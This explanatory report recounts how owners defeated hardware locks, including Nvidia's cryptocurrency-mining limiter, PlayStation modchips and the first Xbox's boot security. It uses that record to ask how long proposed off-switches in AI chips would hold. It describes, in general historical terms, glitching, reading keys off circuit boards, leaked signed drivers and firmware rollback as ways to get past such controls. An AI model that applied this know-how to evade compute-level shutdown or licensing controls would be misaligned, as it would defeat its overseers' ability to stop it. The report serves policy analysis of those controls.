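# How owners defeated manufacturers' hardware locks, and what the record implies for off-switches in AI chips

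## How a manufacturer's lock works and how to measure how long it lasts

A hardware lock is a restriction that a manufacturer builds into a device's chips or firmware and does not intend the owner to remove. Games consoles have locks that block copied games. Some tractors need the dealer's software for certain repairs, and many diesel trucks cut their own engine power when the emissions system reports a fault. For a while, the chip designer Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they mined cryptocurrency. Owners often gain money or convenience by removing a lock, and they and the businesses that serve them have been trying to do so for decades. Their record bears on a newer proposal to build shutdown mechanisms into the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI).

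### When the owner is the attacker

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. An outsider starts with little access, perhaps only what any visitor to a website has, and must gain more. The owner helps defend the machine by installing updates, choosing passwords and unplugging it if something looks wrong.

A manufacturer's hardware lock has to keep out the device's owner. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, use the field's name for this opponent, the "man-at-the-end", who has full control of the device in their own lab. The attacker can watch a program run, pause it, alter it and restart it as often as they like. A failed attempt wastes an evening or, at worst, ruins the device, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. The manufacturer can't rely on other software in the device for help,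 because the attacker controls that too. It can rely only on the protections inside the locked product and on any servers it runs out of the owner's reach.

*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) reviews 571 papers on protecting programs from the people who run them. It holds that, with current practical methods, attackers with enough time and resources will always succeed. The defender's realistic aim is to make the attack a bad investment by delaying it and limiting how widely it can be reused. The review covers software protections, chiefly ways of scrambling a program so that it is hard to read, and leaves out schemes that protect the chips themselves. A lock that starts in silicon can force the owner into slow and expensive physical work, so "always" may be too strong for hardware. But the economic view still applies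 well. A hardware lock imposes a delay and a cost, and owners differ in how much they will pay to get past it.

### How a device checks what it runs

When a player presses the power button on an imaginary games console, the first thing to run is firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls its parts. The firmware then loads the software that checks whether a game disc is genuine. An owner who could replace the firmware with their own could leave out that check.

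The console accepts only signed code. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each program it approves. The console holds a matching public key, which it uses to check these signatures. If the owner changes a single instruction, the signature no longer matches the program and the console stops. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an owner who reads it out of the console still cannot sign the changed program.

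Whatever performs the first check cannot itself be checked, because nothing runs before it. It is called the root of trust, and it is usually a small program that the factory fixes permanently in a chip. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the permanent program verifies the signature on the next stage of firmware and each stage then verifies the one after it. In the console, the permanent program checks a loader, the loader checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the game. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the same kind of chain for phones, and *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes it for the control units in cars. The whole chain depends on the keys and on that first program staying unchanged.

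Neither the owner nor the manufacturer can rewrite the first program, so, as MacDonald and colleagues point out, a flaw in it persists in every device already sold. If someone finds a flaw in the first program during the console's third year on the market, the manufacturer can fix it in consoles it has yet to build. For those already sold, it can at best add obstacles further along the chain.

Later stages are easier to repair, but an owner may be able to undo a repair by reinstalling older firmware. Suppose version 5 of the console's firmware contains a flaw and version 6 removes it. Version 5 still carries the manufacturer's valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it and bring the flaw back. To prevent this, the console stores a minimum version number, which can be raised but never lowered, and rejects any older firmware. Engineers call this anti-rollback protection. It has no effect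 on a console that never received the update, so an owner who wants the flaw will avoid installing version 6.

Fault injection, or glitching, interferes with a chip while it runs, without changing the program or the signature. A chip carries out instructions reliably only within certain limits of voltage and timing. A very brief disturbance at the right moment can make it skip an instruction, possibly the one that halts the console after a bad signature. The console then runs unapproved firmware, even though the code and the signature scheme contain no errors.

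Designers counter induced faults with redundancy. MacDonald and colleagues report that in OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that ships in Chromebook laptops, one early stage of firmware re-checks certain values immediately after matching them. It also stores "true" and "false" as patterns that differ in eight of their eleven bits, where ordinary software would use 1 and 0. A single flipped bit therefore cannot turn a refusal into an approval. Faults remain possible with such measures, but an attacker must induce more of them in succession.

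### Four places where a lock can fail

The physical chip is usually the most expensive place to attack. The owner needs specialised equipment and considerable skill to open the package and read or alter circuits too small to see. Someone who succeeds may learn the console's best-protected secrets, but may have to repeat the work on the next console if each one holds different ones.

The chip sits on a circuit board, where an attacker with a soldering iron can reach the wires that carry signals between the processor, the memory and the disc drive. *SoK*, a study of circuit-board attacks by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, reports that the features an attacker must touch on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. A modchip, a small added circuit that overrides a console's check on what it may run, works at the board level. Most fault injection does too, because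 the attacker causes an error inside the chip by disturbing only the power or the signals that go into it.

The logic of the check can also be wrong because its programmers overlooked a case, even if the chip and board work as designed. Such errors occur even in code that specialists write for the purpose and publish for others to inspect. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches root-of-trust designs for flaws. They tested it on 34 known security bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, and 15 of these were failures such as missing authorisation or faulty signature verification. Across scans of six targets in three projects, maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Not all of these would break a lock, since some are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with another flaw.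 A logic error that does defeat a lock is very easy to reuse, because every device with the same code has the same error.

Finally, the lock depends on the people who approve code and the keys they use to sign it. An employee may leak the console's private key, or the manufacturer may sign a program it should have rejected. A repair technician's authorised software may reach people who were not meant to have it. After a key leaks, every console correctly verifies any program signed with it, so improving the chip or the board will not help.

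A single bypass often involves more than one of these places. An attacker might open one chip at great expense, read the permanent program, and find a logic error in it. Everyone after that needs only the logic error, so the cost of discovering it is a poor guide to what the next owner will have to pay.

### Three measures of duration

Laboratory results are a poor guide to how long a lock will last once owners have it. Of the 571 papers De Sutter and colleagues reviewed, only seven both introduced a new technique and tested the countermeasures an opponent might adopt in response. Real opponents who adapt have attacked products on the market, and three figures describe the results.

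*Time to first bypass* runs from the day the device goes on sale until someone first publicly demonstrates defeating its lock on at least one unit. *Time to usable bypass* runs from the same day until ordinary owners can get a working product or method at a price worth paying. *Share of devices defeated* is the fraction of devices sold whose locks owners have removed by a given date.

Evaluators of smartcards, the chips in bank and identity cards, similarly distinguish between discovering an attack and repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, separates "identification", creating an attack and showing that it succeeds, from "exploitation", repeating it on another card using the first attacker's instructions. Evaluators score each phase, with more points for a harder attack.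 Work that takes more than a month earns five points for time in identification and eight in exploitation. If discovery yields a master key common to all the cards, exploitation earns no points. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) explains why both phases matter: a high initial cost deters attackers with small budgets, and a high cost of repetition keeps an attack from spreading.

Suppose the imaginary console sells ten million units. Three months after launch, a researcher who has spent weeks preparing with laboratory equipment demonstrates a glitch that runs unapproved code on one console. Hardly anyone can copy it. In the fiftieth month, a workshop starts selling a $150 kit that does the same job, and over the following years 200,000 owners install one. The time to first bypass was three months, but the time to usable bypass was more than four years, and owners defeated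 the lock on 2% of the consoles. If most games sell in the first four years, the manufacturer may be satisfied with the lock despite the early bypass.

A hypothetical rival console also sells ten million units, and it goes five years without a public bypass. Then its private key leaks, and within a week a free download can unlock every unit. A year later, four million owners have used it. The rival's lock lasted twenty times as long before its first public bypass, but it ended up defeated on 40% of devices.

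Which lock was better depends on the harm it was meant to prevent. Losses from copied games grow with the number of unlocked consoles, so a console manufacturer cares about the share of devices unlocked. If one unlocked device could do serious damage, the early demonstration would matter more than the low share. It also matters how long the lock needs to last. ENISA's guidance gives the example of a card whose issuer cancels its keys within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is useless against that card, but an attack on a card that holds keys for the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

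All three figures also miss bypasses that attackers keep secret. ENISA's scoring assumes that the first attacker shares everything with the next one, though its guidance acknowledges that criminals working for profit may not share with their rivals. Secrecy may slow the spread of a method, but it also keeps the bypass out of the public record. The recorded time to first bypass is therefore the longest that the lock can have held against everyone, since someone may have broken it earlier in private.

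### What US law forbids

The law can also widen the gap between a first bypass and a usable one. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright can protect firmware, so the ban covers consoles and tractors as well as films. The section separately forbids "trafficking", which includes making, importing or selling tools designed mainly for circumvention. The statute contains some permanent exemptions, for example for security testing, and every three years the public can petition for temporary ones. Petitioners must show that the ban harms lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within the next three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress then adopts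 the exemptions for three years. Only Congress, not this procedure, can legalise the trade in tools, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) explains, so an owner may have permission to unlock a machine while a business that sells the tools to do it breaks the law. The current exemptions, published in the Federal Register (2024), cover the repair and lawful modification of vehicles, including farm machinery, but give no protection from environmental regulations. For consoles, the repair exemption covers only the optical drive. The next set will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices.

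### The question about AI chips

Proposed off-switches for AI chips include a kill signal, which tells a running chip to stop, and a dead-man switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would work only with a valid licence, and lists resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. How long would the mechanism hold if an operator had thousands of these chips in its own building and a strong motive to keep them running?

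## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling the RTX 3060, a graphics card (the board that produces a computer's images) that ran games at full speed but slowed to about half speed when used to mine Ethereum. Ethereum is a network that keeps a shared record of payments in its own cryptocurrency. Until September 2022 it paid people, called miners, whose computers helped to extend that record. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) describes mining as a race in which every miner's machine guesses at a code that the network will accept, and about every 13 seconds one of them succeeds and earns a reward. Miners commonly join pools, which divide the rewards by hash rate, the number of guesses each machine makes per second. A card that makes 100 million guesses a second (100 MH/s) therefore earns twice as much as one that makes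 50 million, so the value of removing Nvidia's lock can be calculated in dollars per day.

### Why Nvidia wanted slower cards

Ethereum's mining puzzle depended on fast memory, which ordinary graphics cards have. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) reports that some cryptocurrencies chose puzzles of this kind to keep specialised mining chips from taking over. As a result, miners and gamers competed for the same cards.

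Ethereum's price rose steeply in late 2020, during a worldwide chip shortage, and graphics cards sold out. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards in the first three months of 2021, a quarter of those shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). The consultancy Bitpro estimated that miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards over eighteen months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* equates that to about 10% of all graphics chips sold in the period, a wider count that includes laptops. Gamers who found a card often paid a reseller far more than the list price.

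Nvidia presented the limit as a way to get cards to gamers. It announced the limit on its blog on 18 February 2021, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), along with a separate line of cards without monitor outputs for professional miners. Nvidia also had commercial reasons, which *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) describes. The mining-only cards fetched higher prices, and miners who stayed away from gaming cards could not flood the second-hand market with them when the boom ended, as miners had in 2018.

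The mining-only cards were hard to sell against unrestricted gaming cards. The fastest reached 86 MH/s on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 gaming card reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. AnandTech thought the mining card would make financial sense only at around $600.

### How the limiter worked

A console can block any game that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia could not block all unsigned programs, because customers buy its cards partly to run their own software, for uses such as weather simulation and gene sequencing. Its limiter therefore had to detect mining from an unfamiliar program's behaviour.

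Nvidia put this detection at least partly in the driver, the software through which the computer controls the card. Smith explains that Ethereum mining is fairly easy to spot because it consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, and memory speed limits how fast it runs. Games and most other programs don't behave like that. When the driver recognised the pattern, it cut the hash rate by about half. Two months after the launch, Smith noted in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that the driver also checked for circumstantial signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor attached.

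A mining detector that is too sensitive also slows down customers' other work, though Smith had not seen the limiter react to anything except mining. If the detector is too narrow, miners can change their programs to avoid detection.

Nvidia also had to stop owners from installing a driver without the limit, so it required the card's firmware and driver to carry its signature. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* recounts that before the launch, Smith publicly doubted that Nvidia was telling the whole story about a limit in the driver. Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's head of communications, replied that "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware) prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

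### From the signed driver to the full unlock

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. On 16 March, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that one of Nvidia's own drivers let the card mine at full speed. Nvidia had released the driver the week before to software developers and people who test early versions of Windows. The company confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

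By then copies of the driver were circulating. The card accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature, and the driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it indefinitely. Smith pointed out that the damage was limited, because the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the checks for mining rigs still operated. Even so, an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit at the time.

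Nvidia fixed the flaw in new cards with a form of anti-rollback protection. On 29 April it announced that RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May would require a driver newer than the leaked one. Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned tiny one-way fuses in the new chips so that they rejected old firmware, and that the new firmware rejected old drivers. Cards that customers already owned kept the flaw. On 18 May Nvidia announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have the limiter, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). It left out the RTX 3090, whose $1,500 list price made it a poorer investment for miners. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, limited cards made up over 80% of the current-generation gaming cards Nvidia shipped in the three months to 1 August 2021.

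The revised limiter held for about three months before mining programs partly bypassed it. In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced that it could recover about 70% of a limited card's full hash rate, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). At least one rival program did the same. Nvidia responded in its driver updates. Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs* reported that by February 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti with a recent driver was back to about 60 MH/s, roughly half speed. But miners did not need recent drivers, which mostly bring improvements for games.

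The limiter restricted Ethereum but not most other cryptocurrencies, so some programmers wrote software that used the idle 30% of the card to mine a second currency.

Miners wanted a complete unlock so much that criminals offered them a fake one. In February 2022 a developer known only as Sergey advertised a utility that would restore full speed by modifying the card's firmware and installing altered drivers. Tom's Hardware was somewhat sceptical, because both the firmware and the drivers were supposed to be cryptographically protected. It later added a warning that the installer appeared to infect a Windows component.

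Early in 2022, a group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen about a terabyte of Nvidia's internal data, including card schematics and the code of drivers and firmware. The security firm Sophos reproduced a message from a screenshot in which the alleged thieves threatened to publish hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limiter from all its 30-series cards. This demand is well attested but not certain, because the evidence for it is the screenshot. In the same conversation, the group claimed to be selling its own tool to unlock the cards. Digital Trends reported a further claim that the tool needed no firmware change, but could not say whether the tool was real. Nvidia did not give in, since its cards still had the limiter in May.

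On 7 May 2022 NiceHash announced a full unlock for every limited model except the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, which used a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that a test card rose from 77 megahashes per second (MH/s) with earlier workarounds to between 108 and 110. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* relays another test, which found a rise from about 85–88 MH/s to 117, though some users of other models saw no improvement. The software ran only on Windows at first. A competitor, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock almost immediately. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reports that on 19 May NiceHash released an update that restored 90% of full speed on the last two models.

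The first bypass of the original limiter appeared in under three weeks. For the revised version, partial recovery of mining speed took about three months and full recovery a little over eleven. In both cases, the first bypass was a file that anyone could download and use. The share of devices defeated is unknown. NiceHash claimed to have released computing power "for millions of people worldwide", according to The Cryptonomist, but that is advertising, and the company gave no count of unlocked cards.

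### Evading the detector without breaking the signature

Nothing in the public record shows that anyone forged Nvidia's signature. The March 2021 driver had a real one, so the signature check worked correctly and the people who released the file were at fault. The later bypasses came in mining programs, which never needed a signature. NiceHash's release for the last two models required a recent version of Nvidia's own driver, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Programmers most likely rearranged the mining work until the limiter stopped detecting it, or reacted to it less.

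Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reported that some miners seemed to need "hacked" card firmware to get full speed with the March 2021 driver. If those cards ran altered firmware, a signature check had failed somewhere. But Tom's Hardware needed no such firmware in its own test, and it did not establish what the miners had installed.

NiceHash never explained how its full unlock worked. Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, presumed that it wanted to keep Nvidia from fixing the flaw, while KitGuru, in *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thought it was hiding the method from rival software companies. Both motives are plausible. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell which part of the detection failed, or whether the flaw was in the driver, the firmware or the chip. They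 also can't rule out that the stolen Nvidia data helped, though no published evidence connects that data to the unlock.

Evasion hurt Nvidia less than a leaked signing key would have, because miners had to find a new way around the detector whenever Nvidia changed it. The third version resisted the method that had fully unlocked earlier versions, but miners could refuse updates to keep new detection off cards they already owned.

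### What the unlock was worth

An RTX 3080 mines at about 98 MH/s without the limiter. The limiter halves that to 49 MH/s, and the partial bypass of August 2021 would raise it to about 69 MH/s. On 2 September 2021, Wilson recorded estimated revenue of $11.75 a day for the card at full speed, or 12 cents per MH/s.

By May 2022 mining paid much less. Tom's Hardware then put the profit from an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti, running at about 110 MH/s, at $3.50 a day. Wilson's figure is revenue, so comparing the two means adding the cost of electricity to the profit. The similar RTX 3090 draws about 290 watts when mining, which costs 70 cents a day at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Revenue was therefore about $4.20 a day, or 3.8 cents for each MH/s.

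The table multiplies these rates by the three speeds of the RTX 3080, then by 1,000 for a mining farm. All amounts are daily revenue before electricity costs.

| Speed of an RTX 3080 | One card, September 2021 | Farm of 1,000, September 2021 | One card, May 2022 | Farm of 1,000, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter working (49 MH/s) | $5.88 | $5,880 | $1.86 | $1,860 |
| Partial bypass (69 MH/s) | $8.23 | $8,230 | $2.61 | $2,610 |
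| No limit (98 MH/s) | $11.76 | $11,760 | $3.72 | $3,720 |

In September 2021 the limiter, working as designed, would have cost a farm of 1,000 cards $5,880 a day, or more than $2 million over a year if revenue stayed constant. A farm could have hired specialists to defeat it and still saved money. The partial bypass already recovered $2,350 of that daily loss, so a full unlock would have recovered another $3,530. When the full unlock arrived in May 2022, it added only about $1,110 a day for a farm already using the partial bypass, and $1.11 a day for the owner of a single card.

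The extra income was also due to end soon. Ethereum's developers had long planned to abandon mining and give the job of extending the record to people who put up the network's currency as a stake. After several delays they made the change, known as the Merge, on 15 September 2022, 131 days after NiceHash's announcement. If mining revenue had stayed at its May level, the full unlock would have earned about $146 more per card than the partial bypass over that time, or $146,000 more for the farm. The true figure was probably lower, since Ethereum's price kept falling into June.

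After the Merge, mining Ethereum paid nothing. Miners could switch to other currencies, but Kiffer and colleagues found that five months later these paid only about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid for the same computing power. At an eighth of the May figure, an unlimited RTX 3080 would have earned about 47 cents a day, less than the 54 cents of electricity it would have used at the same assumed price. Even so, at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was still running on other networks. In forum posts the researchers found, miners said they were betting on a recovery, heating their homes with the cards or mining out of conviction.

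Nvidia no longer had much reason to keep the limiter. In October 2022 an RTX 3080 Ti owner found that the latest driver let the card mine at 112 MH/s with no special software. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had dropped the limit without mentioning it in the release notes, and described this as an attempt to clear unsold stock.

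### Did the limiter reduce mining demand?

The limiter may still have served its purpose, because the revised version kept most new cards below full speed from late May 2021 until May 2022, and by then the boom was over. It also made a limited card a much worse investment for miners. Wilson found that new RTX 3080s resold for an average of $1,661 in the summer of 2021. At September's rates, and ignoring electricity costs, a card bought at that price would have paid for itself in 141 days at full speed and 283 days at half speed. A half-speed card bought in early September would therefore have broken even in mid-June 2022. At the time of purchase, Ethereum's developers were planning to end mining in the first half of 2022, so a careful buyer might well have decided against it.

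The partial bypass weakened this effect by cutting the payback time to about 202 days. Miners had other reasons to buy limited cards. Mui reports in *NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say* that cards were so scarce that miners took whatever they could find, and that those who mined other currencies lost nothing to the limiter. Notebookcheck quotes NiceHash as saying that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". NiceHash earns its money from miners and had an interest in belittling the lock, so its statement is weak evidence on its own.

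Resale prices offer a better, though imperfect, test. From June to September 2021, after limited cards had reached the shops, average resale prices for the four models Wilson studied still ranged from 154% to 257% of their launch prices. A 1% rise in Ethereum's price on a given day was associated with a 0.22% rise in the resale price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti. The RTX 3070 and 3090, which offered less hash rate for the money, showed no significant link. One would expect this pattern if miners were still setting the price of the cards that suited them best. However, Wilson assigned every card its full hash rate and did not separate limited cards from older, unlimited ones, so miners may have been bidding mainly for the older stock.

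Sales of Nvidia's mining-only cards are just as ambiguous. If the limiter had driven miners away from gaming cards, some of them should have bought these instead. Nvidia sold $266 million worth in the quarter to 1 August 2021, short of its $400 million forecast, and expected little revenue from them afterwards, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*. Miners may have kept buying gaming cards, or they may have bought fewer cards of any kind because mining had become less profitable.

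Other causes were at work when card prices did ease. The limiter arrived in mid-2021, as cryptocurrency prices fell and China cracked down on mining, and TechRadar's *Current cryptomining woes mean PC gamers could finally snag a new Nvidia* lists all three among the possible explanations. The longer decline began around the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022), and by early May some cards sold at or below list price. If the limiter had been reducing mining demand, its defeat that month should have raised prices again. Instead, Fortune (2022) reported in June that miners might be selling off their spare cards, while the chief executive of PC equipment maker Corsair expected prices to drop below list. The full unlock had made a partly unlocked card mine about 40% faster, but a new RTX 3080 Ti earning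 $3.50 a day needed nearly a year to pay for itself, and Ethereum mining was to end within months.

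## Console modchips from the PlayStation to the Xbox 360

Nvidia made its profit when it sold a graphics card, whatever the buyer then did with it, but console makers often lose money on the machine itself. Harrison and colleagues, whose study of circuit-board attacks covers Microsoft's consoles at length, explain that manufacturers price the hardware below cost to attract customers and recover the loss through royalties on games. If a company loses $50 on each console and collects $8 for each game, it profits only from customers who buy at least seven games. It loses the full $50 on someone who plays only pirated copies or uses the console as a cheap computer. Console makers also need the lock to stop cheating, which drives paying players away from online games.

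Many owners wanted an unlocked console so they could play free copies of games, and some wanted to play Japanese games not sold in their own country. Others wanted to run their own programs. The first Xbox was close to an ordinary PC, and at $149 in 2005 it was still an attractive one for people who installed Linux, a free operating system.

Microsoft relied on a single security system to prevent all these uses, so people with little else in common attacked the same lock. Steil (2005) suggests in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that this is one reason the Xbox was hacked before the PlayStation 2 and the GameCube. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so Linux programmers had no reason to break into it. But Steil, who belonged to the group that brought Linux to the Xbox, acknowledges that the Xbox may simply have had the weakest lock of the three.

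### The PlayStation and its region code

Sony's first PlayStation, which went on sale in Japan in December 1994, read its games from CD-ROMs. According to the electronics website Hackaday, earlier CD consoles had no copy protection on their discs because recorders were too expensive for most people. One Hackaday reader recalls paying about £700 for a recorder and £5 for each blank disc. At those prices, someone copying £25 games would have had to make 35 copies to recover the price of the recorder. But recorders were getting cheaper, so Sony could not count on their price to protect the console for its whole life.

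Sony therefore gave each disc a feature that home recorders could not reproduce. The data on a CD lies along a spiral track, and Sony pressed this track with a slight, deliberate wobble near the centre of each PlayStation disc. The wobble carried a short code for the region where Sony sold the disc. When the console started, its drive read the code and compared it with the console's region. A copied disc had no code and an imported disc had the wrong one, so the console rejected both.

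The correct code never changed and was the same for every disc and console in a region. A modchip only had to send that code on the wire where the drive's electronics expected it, which a small microcontroller (a very simple computer on one chip) could easily do. Sony could have made this harder by using a new random number for each check and accepting only a reply computed from that number with a secret key. A chip that repeated a fixed code would then have failed.

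The PlayStation didn't check the software on the disc either. Prado notes in *Breaking the console* that once a disc had passed the region check, the processor would run whatever was on it. The console examined the disc only at start-up, so some owners didn't need a chip. They started the console with a genuine disc and then swapped in a copy. According to the PS1 Developer wiki's *Modchips*, Sony added another check to later consoles, and owners responded by swapping discs twice.

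The same code identified a disc's region and showed that the disc was genuine, so one chip defeated both restrictions, and importers and copiers bought the same product. It isn't clear which group mattered more at first. A Hackaday writer who fitted the chips in the 1990s says imports were the main attraction because early blank discs held too little data for Sony's games. Several readers reject that explanation, including one who says capacity was never a problem and recalls burning hundreds of discs for people while at college.

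Prado says dozens of modchip designs appeared within a year of the PlayStation's launch. Hackaday's account begins in 1996, which roughly agrees if Prado is counting from the Western launch in September 1995. A usable bypass followed the first one with little delay, because the first chips were already products that a person with a soldering iron could install.

Copying then made the chips cheaper. Early customers ordered them by mail from advertisements in games magazines. In 1997 "Old Crow", a clone of an earlier chip, appeared and its source code became public, so anyone with the right equipment could load the program onto a blank microcontroller. Later that year a version for a newer microcontroller brought prices down to about their current level, according to the PS1 Developer wiki, which gives no figures. Hackaday's *Burning your own PS1 modchip is easy* (2020) puts the cost of making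 one at "just a few bucks". Sony could hardly block the supply of blank microcontrollers, because manufacturers used them in all sorts of ordinary products.

Sony could not change the drives in consoles it had already sold, but it could add modchip checks to new games. Early modchips supplied the region code continuously, whereas a genuine disc produces it only while the laser is reading the wobble near the centre. A game could therefore check for the code at another time and stop if it was present, as *Dino Crisis 2* did. As a Hackaday reader notes, these checks also stopped people from playing genuine discs on modified consoles. Designers then produced "stealth" modchips that supplied the code only during start-up. These arrived late in the console's life, and in Hackaday's view only the most dedicated players still bothered to install one.

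### The first Xbox and its exposed key

Microsoft's Xbox, released in November 2001, checked the software as well as the disc. It ran a game only if it carried Microsoft's signature, and the Linux group found no error in the code that verified signatures. The weakness was in the earlier steps, which were meant to ensure that nobody had replaced that code.

The first program to run, the console's root of trust, was only 512 bytes long. It decrypted the second program and checked that it was genuine. The first program would have been safest inside the processor, but a custom processor would have cost more than the standard Intel one Microsoft was using, so Microsoft put the program in a support chip. Whenever the console started, the program crossed the circuit board to the processor unencrypted, along with the key to the second program. According to Harrison and colleagues, Microsoft assumed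 that this connection was too fast for amateur equipment to read and that nobody with professional equipment would want to.

Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), read the console's secret program within months. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) compares what each possible attack would have required. Opening the support chip would have required a specialist laboratory and an electron microscope. Reading the console's main memory would have meant tapping at least 128 signals at once, while the connection that carried the secret program had only ten.

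Commercial instruments for reading such a connection cost over $25,000. Huang designed an adapter board that cost $33 to make and attached it to a programmable chip from his thesis work. He estimated that a suitable new chip would cost about $50. Together, the two main parts would cost about $83, roughly one three-hundredth of the commercial price, excluding smaller parts, his time and the years he had spent learning to design such equipment.

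Huang's memo is dated 26 May 2002, and Reuters' *MIT Grad Student Hacks Into Xbox Security System* (2002) reported on 3 June that he had released it over the weekend. The time to first bypass was therefore about six and a half months. Every Xbox then on sale contained the same key, so reading it from one console was enough.

Huang had lost some time to a plausible start-up program in the console's rewritable memory that decrypted nothing correctly. He took it for a decoy. Steil, writing three years later, says it was an old version of the secret program, which Microsoft's software tools had included by accident. This seems more likely, because the old version used a cipher (encryption method) that Microsoft had since abandoned.

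The change of cipher had also broken the check on the second program. To save space, the first program checked only that the last four bytes, once decrypted, matched a fixed value. With the cipher Microsoft had originally planned, altering any part of the encrypted program would have scrambled everything after it, including those four bytes. The replacement cipher decrypted each byte separately, so someone who knew the key could alter the middle of the program without changing the last four bytes.

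Even the original plan would have failed once outsiders had the key. As Huang points out, anyone who had the key and knew the expected ending could encrypt a new program that passed the check. He recommended a public-key signature instead but doubted that the code for it would fit in 512 bytes, and more space inside the chip would have cost Microsoft more.

Microsoft rushed out a second version, scrapping thousands of finished support chips. It changed the key, but the new key still crossed the board unencrypted. It also added a check using a hash, a short value calculated from a whole program that should change if any part of the program changes. The check had to be very small, so Microsoft adapted a compact cipher. This cipher gives the same hash when certain pairs of bits change together, a flaw that a standard textbook had already warned about. The Linux group extracted the new secret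 program within days of obtaining the revised consoles, about two weeks after they first appeared.

The second version also kept a fault that Microsoft had not yet discovered. If the check failed, the first program was supposed to stop the processor by running past the last memory address. AMD processors stop there, but Intel's continue from the first address, where an owner could have placed other instructions. Early Xbox prototypes used AMD processors, and Steil concludes that Microsoft never repeated the test after switching to Intel.

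By 2003 owners could unlock an Xbox without adding a chip. Prado describes how several games, including *MechAssault*, did not limit the length of the data they loaded from a saved game. A doctored saved game could overwrite part of the console's memory and, because Xbox games ran with full privileges, take control of the whole machine. The games carried valid signatures, so the console accepted them as designed. The Linux group had this method working in January 2003. By Steil's account, it tried to negotiate with Microsoft, received no useful reply and published in July.

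### The Xbox 360: a stronger processor and a weak disc drive

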